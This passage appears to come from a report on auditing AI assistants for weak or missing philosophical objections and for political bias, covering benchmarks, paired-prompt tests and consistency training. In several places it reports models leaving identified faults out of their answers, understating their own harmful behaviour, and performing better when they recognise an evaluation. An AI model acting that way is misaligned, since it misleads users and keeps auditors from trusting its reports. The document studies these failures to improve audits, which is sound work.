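Some of the missing criticism is visible in a model's written reasoning. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on faulty questions, most with images, and compared five models' reasoning with their final answers. On average, 46% of the faults identified in a model's reasoning were missing from its answer, with a range from 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision. The five models identified similar numbers of faults in their reasoning, so they differed mainly in how many they included in their answers. *RPCBench* (2026) reports a lower figure,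 about 27%, for seven models asked to make recommendations from faulty premises.

Models can also fail to apply checks they are able to perform. In Pradhan and Goley's experiments, all six models nearly always spotted an impossibly precise statistic about customer retention when they reviewed it alone. But when they had to weigh several conflicting sources, adding impossible statistics to a source raised its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Instructions to check the numbers made some models rely less on the impossible statistics, but those models also relied less on valid ones. Similarly, telling an assistant to "be more critical" might produce more objections without improving their quality.

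All these tests used known faults, and nobody seems to have measured the gap for philosophical objections. An auditor can create some known faults by planting a clear error in a few of the defences, such as the claim that the total view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Saunders and colleagues used planted flaws to test people, who found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with a model's critiques.

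### How to ask the model directly

An auditor should ask the model for a stronger objection rather than ask whether it held one back, because models' descriptions of their own behaviour are poor evidence. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between what models said they would do in a described situation and what they did, and the models understated their harmful behaviour.

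Asking the model to compare objections can reveal more, because recognising a good criticism is usually easier than producing one. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of a set of questions correctly but agreed with a much stronger model's verdicts on critiques 95.3% of the time. Those questions had right answers, so the gap between recognising and producing may be smaller in philosophy.

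Models also tend to prefer what they have written. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, reports that models preferred their own replies in 92.8% of comparisons between replies of similar length. They often argued that an omission was right. The auditor should therefore have someone else rewrite both objections in the same style, remove any sign of their source, and show them in both orders.

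The result helps a developer decide what to fix:

| What the model does when asked | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Produces a better objection than it volunteered | It doesn't use what it can produce | Have it list and compare objections before it answers |
| Fails to produce one, but recognises it as better | It doesn't think of the objection | Give it the reference pool to choose from |
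| Does neither | It doesn't see the objection's force, or has reason to disagree with the judges | Use an objection written by a human critic, and check the ranking |

### Stating a view so that its holders accept it

To check how well the objections are stated, the auditor can use the ideological Turing test, which tests whether someone can state a view they reject well enough for its holders to accept the statement. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it on Econlib (2011). In his version, he would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal.

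Psychologists tried something similar in 1972. According to Econlib, they asked American students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War to write statements that each side would endorse. Students on both sides rejected more of the statements their opponents wrote for them than of those their own side wrote.

More recent results are more encouraging. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, had 600 people in Britain give reasons for and against their own positions on Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines or veganism. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. An opponent's reason passed if the view's holders agreed with it at least as much as with the average reason from their own side. About 54% of the reasons passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological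 Turing Test* reports that supporters of both American parties can also pass.

An auditor could test a model by mixing its statements of the Repugnant Conclusion with statements by real critics of the total view, and asking other critics which ones they accept. This would catch a straw man, because critics wouldn't recognise it as their view.

The test doesn't measure whether an assistant has selected the strongest objections. An assistant could pass every time by stating the measurement objection exactly as its supporters would, yet never mention the Repugnant Conclusion. Brand and colleagues asked raters how strongly they agreed with a reason, not whether it was a good one, so a reason could pass without being one of the best for its side.

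Auditors should also ask critics whether the wording of an objection represents their case well, not just whether they agree with it. Critics would agree with even a weak statement of the Repugnant Conclusion, as long as it was true.

Tone can affect the result in the other direction. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), the libertarian law professor Ilya Somin explains why more readers thought his imitation of a liberal failed than thought it succeeded. One reason he gives is that he used little aggressive rhetoric. Auditors shouldn't mark down a calm, accurate statement of an objection because real critics are angrier.

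### What existing benchmarks measure

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) doesn't test whether a model volunteers the best argument, so an auditor can't use it instead of building a pool. The benchmark combines 33 datasets into 46 tasks. In two of them, a model writes a counterargument, which is scored with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close its meaning is to that of a reference text. A model that raised the Repugnant Conclusion would score badly if the reference was about measuring wellbeing. Ajjour and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scores have limits for written arguments. Other tasks ask models to rate or rank arguments, which is closer to what an auditor needs, but the models don't have to come up with the arguments themselves.

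*Auditing Counterfire* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2024) describes a dataset of 32,000 machine-written counterarguments to opinions posted on Reddit. People rated a sample for content, grammar, logic, relevance and overall effectiveness. Readers usually preferred human counterarguments to the best machine-written ones.

In *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models* (2025), Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri rated counterarguments on opposition, relatedness, specificity, factuality and persuasiveness. They removed philosophical questions from their 150 examples, partly because models often answered them with safe generalities. The dataset therefore omits a subject where users especially need good objections.

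A relevant objection can still be weak. The measurement objection to the total view is relevant, true and easy to state clearly, so it could score well on all three and still give a reader little reason to reject the view.

Persuasiveness seems to be a closer measure of an objection's strength, but it also depends on the reader and the wording. A vivid story about one unhappy family might persuade more people than the argument that no one is wronged by never coming into existence, because the argument is harder to follow. The audit needs judges who know the other available objections and can say how much an objection should persuade someone.

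### When experts disagree about strength

Those judges will often disagree. Saunders and colleagues found that even when people compared critiques of short summaries, they agreed on which was more helpful only about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Philosophers comparing objections to a contested thesis will probably agree less.

Experts disagree even about the Repugnant Conclusion. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a joint statement published in *Utilitas*, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers held that theories of population ethics should not be required to avoid the conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of research. Some took this position because they think the conclusion is true, while others are unsure but don't think it would matter much if it were.

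A panel drawn from these 29 might rank the objection well below the top, but a panel of philosophers who find the conclusion unacceptable would put it first. An assistant that always raised the objection would then get a low score from the first panel and a high score from the second for the same answers.

The statement doesn't show that the objection is weak, because someone can deny that the objection rules out a theory and still consider it the best objection available. The signatories also chose to sign, so the statement doesn't show how opinion divides across the field. But they include leading specialists, so an auditor can't dismiss their view as a mistake.

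Averaging the judges' rankings hides this kind of disagreement. If half the judges rank an objection first and half rank it ninth, its average rank is fifth, the same as an objection that every judge ranks fifth. Photography critics disagree too, and *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) allows for this by comparing a model's critique of a picture with several human critiques instead of one correct answer.

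Auditors can do something similar by reporting a range of rankings. In the worked example, the score of 4 might come from combining all the judges. Scoring the same 40 objections by each group's ranking could give these results:

| Whose ranking | Hits in the top three | Probability of so few by chance |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 4 | 1.6% |
| Judges who reject the thesis | 3 | 0.5% |
| Judges who accept the thesis | 7 | 18% |

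The model clearly did worse than chance by the critics' ranking, but the evidence is inconclusive by the defenders' ranking. Defenders may give a low rank to any objection they believe they have answered, and critics may overrate the one that convinced them, so neither group is obviously the better judge.

The auditor can also look for results that hold for every judge on the panel. If every judge ranks the same 25 of the model's 40 objections in the bottom half, the developer can't blame those rankings on disagreement among experts. Counting only the objections that every judge ranks low will miss some failures, but a developer would find the result hard to dispute.

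### Model judges and models that recognise an audit

Human specialists are slow and expensive, so auditors will want to use language models as judges. Using them to match objections to a pool is reasonable if people check a sample. In the *MMPCBench* experiments, Li and colleagues found that a panel of three models gave the same verdict as human annotators 78% of the time. That is useful for a large audit, but there are enough errors to change a close result.

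Ranking objections by strength is riskier, because a model judge and the audited model may underrate the same unusual objection. The audited model would then leave it out, and the judge would mark the omission as correct. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) found that even some of the models best at finding errors in reasoning were noticeably worse at finding errors in their own. Model judges may also favour machine-written criticism. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, they preferred leading models' critiques to human ones in most comparisons, though the models' critiques may have been better.

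An auditor can test a model judge by giving it objections that only one or two specialists suggested but that the human judges ranked highly. If the model consistently ranks these objections lower than the human judges did, the auditor shouldn't use it to rank objections.

A model may also recognise a test and raise better objections than it gives ordinary users. A list of 40 famous theses, each followed by a request for an objection, looks nothing like normal use. The auditor should take the wording from real users' questions, spread the questions among unrelated requests, and finish collecting ordinary answers before asking anything directly. *DistressBench* collected its ordinary replies months before questioning the models about what was missing, so the later questions couldn't influence those replies.

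Developers could also train a model on a published pool, deliberately or by accident. The model would then do well on those theses without improving on others. Keeping some theses secret until the audit is over prevents this. Publishing them afterwards lets outsiders check the rankings, but the next audit will then need new ones.

To check whether the model performs differently when it detects a test, the auditor can run the same theses twice, once disguised as ordinary questions and once announced as a test of objections. If the model does much better on the announced version, the auditor should report the disguised score, because it is closer to what users get. Similar scores are only weak evidence that detection makes no difference, since the model may have detected the test in both versions.

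## Auditing many answers for a consistent lean

Suppose an assistant ends its defence of the total view with "some philosophers disagree", and its defence of a person-affecting view with a paragraph on that view's problems. Each ending is accurate and defensible on its own. The lean is visible only when someone compares the two answers, which ordinary users have no reason to do.

Two answers can't establish a lean, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose an auditor compares 10 matched pairs of answers and the total view gets gentler treatment in 6. A model with no lean would produce a split at least that uneven about 75% of the time. If the total view gets gentler treatment in 120 of 200 pairs, the share is still 60%, but a model with no lean would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.6% of the time.

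*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a political example. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 answered with ten numbered charges. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered a shorter critique of particular laws and movements. Declining to attack a religion and providing the criticism a user asks for are both reasonable policies. The bias comes from following one for Islam and the other for Christianity.

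### How a paired-prompt test works

A paired-prompt test sends a model matching requests from opposite sides and compares the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a large automated version:

1. The researchers combined 150 topics, mostly from American politics, with 9 types of task, such as arguing for a position, writing an essay or telling a funny story. This gave 1,350 pairs of requests.
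2. They sent each model both requests in a pair, for example one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three properties. Even-handedness means that both answers show similar depth, engagement and evidence. The other two are whether an answer acknowledges opposing perspectives and whether the model refuses.
4. The grader gave each property a probability. Anthropic turned these into yes or no at a threshold of 0.5 and reported percentages.

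In a November 2025 comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). The comparison was imperfect because some models ran with their usual system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) and others ran without them.

Those models are now old, and newer ones score near the top of the scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. In October 2026 Anthropic reported 99% for three even newer models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site tested two of those models on 36 prompt pairs of its own, and a judge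 from another company passed 34 to 36 of them. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 81% to 99%, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's figure.

A high score can hide a lean because it doesn't show which side did worse in the pairs that failed. A score of 95% leaves about 68 failures out of 1,350. The model is merely inconsistent if those failures divide evenly between the sides, but if 60 of them favour one side, it has a lean that appears in a small share of pairs. An auditor should report the direction of the failures as well as their number.

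The score for opposing perspectives is even less useful for judging a balance safeguard, because an assistant could score close to 100% by adding the measurement objection to every answer. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

### When the graders disagree

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against two other models. On even-handedness, it agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. These figures are less impressive because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time.

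The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes where GPT-5 and Claude disagreed when grading pairs of answers. Claude failed two kinds of pairs that GPT-5 sometimes passed: those in which one answer did little more than observe that the issue was complex, and those in which both answers helped but one was clearly better argued.

An auditor of balance safeguards needs a strict grader. A lenient one could call a pair of answers even-handed when the assistant defends the total view with a full argument but answers a request to defend a person-affecting view with "philosophers hold a range of opinions".

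### Scoring each answer separately

OpenAI took a different approach in October 2025. Its researchers wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions that ranged from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A grading model scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias, looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
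- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 for bias and GPT-4o scored 0.107, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's sample answers didn't score zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones.

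Scoring answers separately can catch a fault that affects both sides equally, such as amplifying whatever the user already believes. It may miss a difference like the one between GPT-5.5's answers on Christianity and Islam, since each answer could look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so a user can't infer from this figure how likely a political answer is to be slanted.

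### Equal tone without useful answers

Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, list 38 techniques of covert bias in seven categories. Although they had politics in mind, the categories also fit answers about population ethics:

| Category | How it might look in an answer about the total view |
|---|---|
| Information selection | Describing the view's hard cases and none of its rivals' |
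| Framing and emphasis | Placing the Repugnant Conclusion in the middle of a long paragraph |
| Word choice | Defenders "point out", while critics "claim" |
| Agency and causality | "Critics raise a fair worry, but the view remains powerful" |
| Sourcing and authority | Naming the defenders and calling the critics "some people" |
| Rhetorical deflection | Replying to a straw man, such as a duty to have many children |
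| Double standards of evidence | Questioning the critics' intuitions and accepting the defenders' |

To measure such bias, Phan and colleagues matched 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded counterparts, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to present every subject as good, as bad, as right and as wrong, with five wordings of each request, which made 1,000 pairs. GPT-5.5 then compared the two answers in each pair and rated how far their rhetoric differed, for Sentiment Consistency. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rated the usefulness of each answer separately.

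The table includes their scores for some of the same models on Anthropic's public test.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90% on one test and 39.3% on another, although both tests compare answers to opposing requests. Anthropic had warned that fewer models would pass a test that covered more kinds of difference between answers, and Phan and colleagues looked for many more kinds. A score of 90% therefore means little without a description of the test, though comparing models on the same test can still be useful.

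A model can keep its tone equal by being equally unhelpful to everyone. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, had the highest Sentiment Consistency of any existing model in the study (48.6%) and the lowest Helpfulness Consistency (24.4%). Instructions can shift a newer model in the same direction. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's even-handedness instructions, its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

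Training has the same problem. Phan and colleagues report that rewarding symmetry of tone alone drives a model towards hedging, refusals and both-sides answers that never address the request. Rewarding helpfulness alone makes it argue uncritically for whatever the user asked for. They therefore trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on both, using 500 requests to praise or criticise something and 500 open requests such as "Tell me about" a topic. For a request *x* and an answer *y*, the reward was

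$$r(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{help}}(h(y)) & \text{if } x \text{ asks for praise or criticism} \\ r_{\text{bias}}(b(y)) \times r_{\text{aux}}(h_{\text{aux}}(y)) & \text{if } x \text{ is an open request} \end{cases}$$

When a request asks for praise or criticism, only the helpfulness score *h* counts, and the answer loses points for refusing or hedging. For an open request, a judge compares the answer with one example slanted to the left and one slanted to the right, then gives it a bias score *b* from 1 to 5, where 3 is the midpoint. A midpoint answer gets 4 points, a slightly slanted one 2 and a strongly slanted one 1. The judge also rates usefulness, *h*<sub>aux</sub>, giving 0 points to a broken answer, 1 to a noncommittal one and 3 to a substantive one.

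The training system multiplies the balance score by the substance score. A balanced, substantive answer earns 4 × 3 = 12 points, and a balanced but noncommittal answer earns 4 × 1 = 4. A substantive answer with a slight slant earns 2 × 3 = 6, so the model gains nothing by being vague to avoid a slight slant.

The training raised Qwen3-14B's Sentiment Consistency from 20.9% to 61.5%, its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%, and its score on Anthropic's test from 82% to 98%. The trained model had the best average under all four judges that Phan and colleagues tried, but the order of the other models depended on the judge. For example, GPT-5.5 ranked itself above Grok 4.3 for Sentiment Consistency, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked Grok 4.3 higher.

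The midpoint also depends on the two slanted examples, which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if one example is more extreme than the other, the model learns an off-centre midpoint.

A designer who adapts this method to balance safeguards has to change the helpfulness score, which marks down caveats and unrequested opposing views. Otherwise, a safeguard that raised an excellent objection might lose points for hedging. The judge should treat a specific, well-argued objection as part of a helpful answer and penalise only vague objections.

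### Letting people on both sides judge

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define neutrality by how people respond to answers. They first set aside any answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. Of the remaining answers, the neutral one has the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

They tested the definition on 20 disputes about values, such as abortion and gun control. Each of 7,434 Americans stated a position on four issues and rated one AI answer on each. The table gives the average approval, from 0 to 1, for four kinds of answer by GPT-5.4:

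| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One short paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two-paragraph answer came closest to the definition on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than 15%. People's approval fell fairly little on average when an answer included their opponents' case, though conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion. Some participants objected to the format itself, including one who replied to a balanced answer on school vouchers that the issue didn't have two sides.

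This measure has an advantage over automated grading, because people who hold a view can notice when an answer puts it badly. In Andrew Hall's research, 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models. Language models were poor at predicting whether people would find an answer biased. People, including many Democrats, saw nearly all of the models as leaning left.

Approval is still only an impression, and people can approve of an answer because it looks fair. Hall's instructions to be neutral, for example, apparently made answers seem less biased by leading models to use more ambivalent words. In population ethics, most users haven't taken a side yet, so they can't notice that an answer leaves out the best argument for a view they've never encountered. An auditor would need to recruit people who already hold each view.

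### Why forced choices and open questions disagree

Many earlier studies asked language models to agree or disagree with political statements and found that the models lean left. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) explains why the same models can look neutral in conversation. A questionnaire doesn't allow the answer "there are arguments on both sides", so the model has to choose a side. Its default choices may match the answers scored as progressive, even if it would qualify them when free to do so.

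Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One version had no alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably, and its completions were one-sided. It completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and its text described abortion access as a right. The trained version described the healthcare proposal neutrally and summarised the arguments about abortion.

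The training narrowed the range of partisan scores that Tam read from the model's internal activity to less than a quarter of its former width, but it did not remove the model's internal representation of partisanship. Tam warns that inferring and amplifying a user's partisan identity could bring partisan text back. Nearly all the trained model's scores fell on the Republican side of the scale even though its text was neutral, so auditors can't rely on this kind of internal measurement instead of reading the answers. The evidence comes from one small model released in 2024.

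Tam suggests that the left lean in the questionnaires may be due to their format. But users create the same conditions when they ask for a one-word answer. The *Washington Post*'s 30-word limit may have had a similar effect. Auditors should test models with and without such limits on answers and report the results separately.

### Neutrality in government contracts

Developers now have a financial reason to do well on such tests. In July 2025 the White House required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI, and Stray and colleagues report that companies responded by tuning their models against various neutrality evaluations. Anthropic runs its own evaluation before each launch. But there is no agreed way to define or measure neutrality.

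A seller could quote whichever test makes its model look best, so a government buyer should ask who wrote the test, which model graded it, whether the developer added special instructions, and which side did worse when the model failed.

### What tests of symmetry miss

A symmetry test should use only unsettled questions, because a model can treat two sides equally when it shouldn't. Suppose an auditor requests one essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and another arguing that they don't. A model that writes two equally convincing essays gets a perfect score for symmetry but produces false balance.

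Averages can also hide unequal treatment. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, had three models explain parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, using passages they supplied. In the German test, the models' overall scores ranged from 86.6% to 91.8%, but their failures affected some parties more than others. The models did well when the evidence was clear and much worse when it was missing, vague or contradictory. When Peters and colleagues replaced the parties' names with labels such as "Party A", the failures shifted. A philosophy auditor could do the same by giving a model an argument under the heading "View A" and checking whether the model's caveats change when the heading becomes "the total view".

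Most philosophical positions have no natural opposite. Phan and colleagues paired the political philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick, who make a reasonable match, but they also paired empathy with logic, and it is hard to say what equal treatment of those two would mean. The total view has at least four rivals (person-affecting, average, critical-level and variable-value theories), and an assistant may treat it better than one rival and worse than another. An auditor can ask the model to defend all five theories in identically worded requests and compare all ten pairs. Since some theories face more serious objections than others, the auditor also needs a reference pool for each theory to tell whether a difference in treatment is justified.

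A safeguard can pass every test of symmetry and still steer each user. For example, an assistant might argue well for whichever theory the user asks about and then raise only a weak objection to it. Comparing its answers would reveal no lean, because every theory gets the same treatment. But each user would leave too confident in the theory they asked about, whether that was the total view or a rival.

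### Measuring the effect with a swap test

Comparing answers shows how an assistant behaves, but only an experiment on readers can show whether its choices change what people believe. A swap test makes the comparison used earlier to define steering by randomly assigning readers to one of three objections to the total view: A (the Repugnant Conclusion), B (never existing wrongs no one) or C (wellbeing is hard to measure). The researchers should prepare several wordings of each objection, all of similar length, so that one striking phrase doesn't decide the result. Readers rate their confidence in the total view from 0 to 100 after reading the objection and again a week later. The researchers should then show everyone all three objections.

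The test needs many people, because readers differ from one another far more than one objection is likely to move them. The number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \times 25^2}{3^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

Here *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting, 3 points, and *σ* is the standard deviation of readers' answers, 25 points. The value 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, the chance of a false alarm when the objections have the same effect. The value 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting a real 3-point difference. That difference is 0.12 standard deviations, slightly smaller than the effect Shu and colleagues found for GPT-4o's ordinary history summaries.

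Three groups allow three comparisons, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among them raises the required sample to about 1,450 people per group. Also measuring people's confidence before they read would reduce that number. If their first and second answers had a correlation of 0.7, about 560 people per group would be enough for a single comparison. But people who have just stated an opinion may stick to it, which would make the objections look weaker than they are.

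Under the definition of steering, any real difference between the groups counts, in either direction. The researchers have to decide in advance how much evidence they need and how large a difference would call for a change to the safeguard. With 1,090 people per group, the 95% range extends about 2.1 points on either side of the measured difference. If 3 points is the threshold, possible results include:

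| Measured difference | 95% range | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.9 to 7.1 | Steering, and probably enough to act on |
| 2.5 points | 0.4 to 4.6 | Steering, but perhaps too little to act on |
| 1.5 points | −0.6 to 3.6 | Undecided, because 3 points remains possible |
| 0.5 points | −1.6 to 2.6 | Any steering is probably below 3 points |

To find out whether an assistant's habits are at fault, the researchers can add a group that reads good versions of all three objections, then combine the results with a count of the assistant's real answers. Suppose average confidence is 60 after A, 68 after B, 74 after C and 57 after all three. If the assistant raises A in 20% of its answers, B in 10% and C in 70%, its average reader ends at

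$$0.2 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 68 + 0.7 \times 74 = 70.6$$

or about 14 points above the readers who saw everything. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have run such a test on an AI's philosophical objections.

Repeating the test on many theses would show whether the assistant's errors follow a pattern. If users end up too confident in the theories of one philosophical school and too doubtful of that school's rivals, the assistant has a consistent lean. If they end up too confident in whatever thesis they asked about, the assistant is too lenient with every argument it makes. If the errors show no pattern, the assistant has no consistent lean, although each user is still misled about the thesis they asked about.
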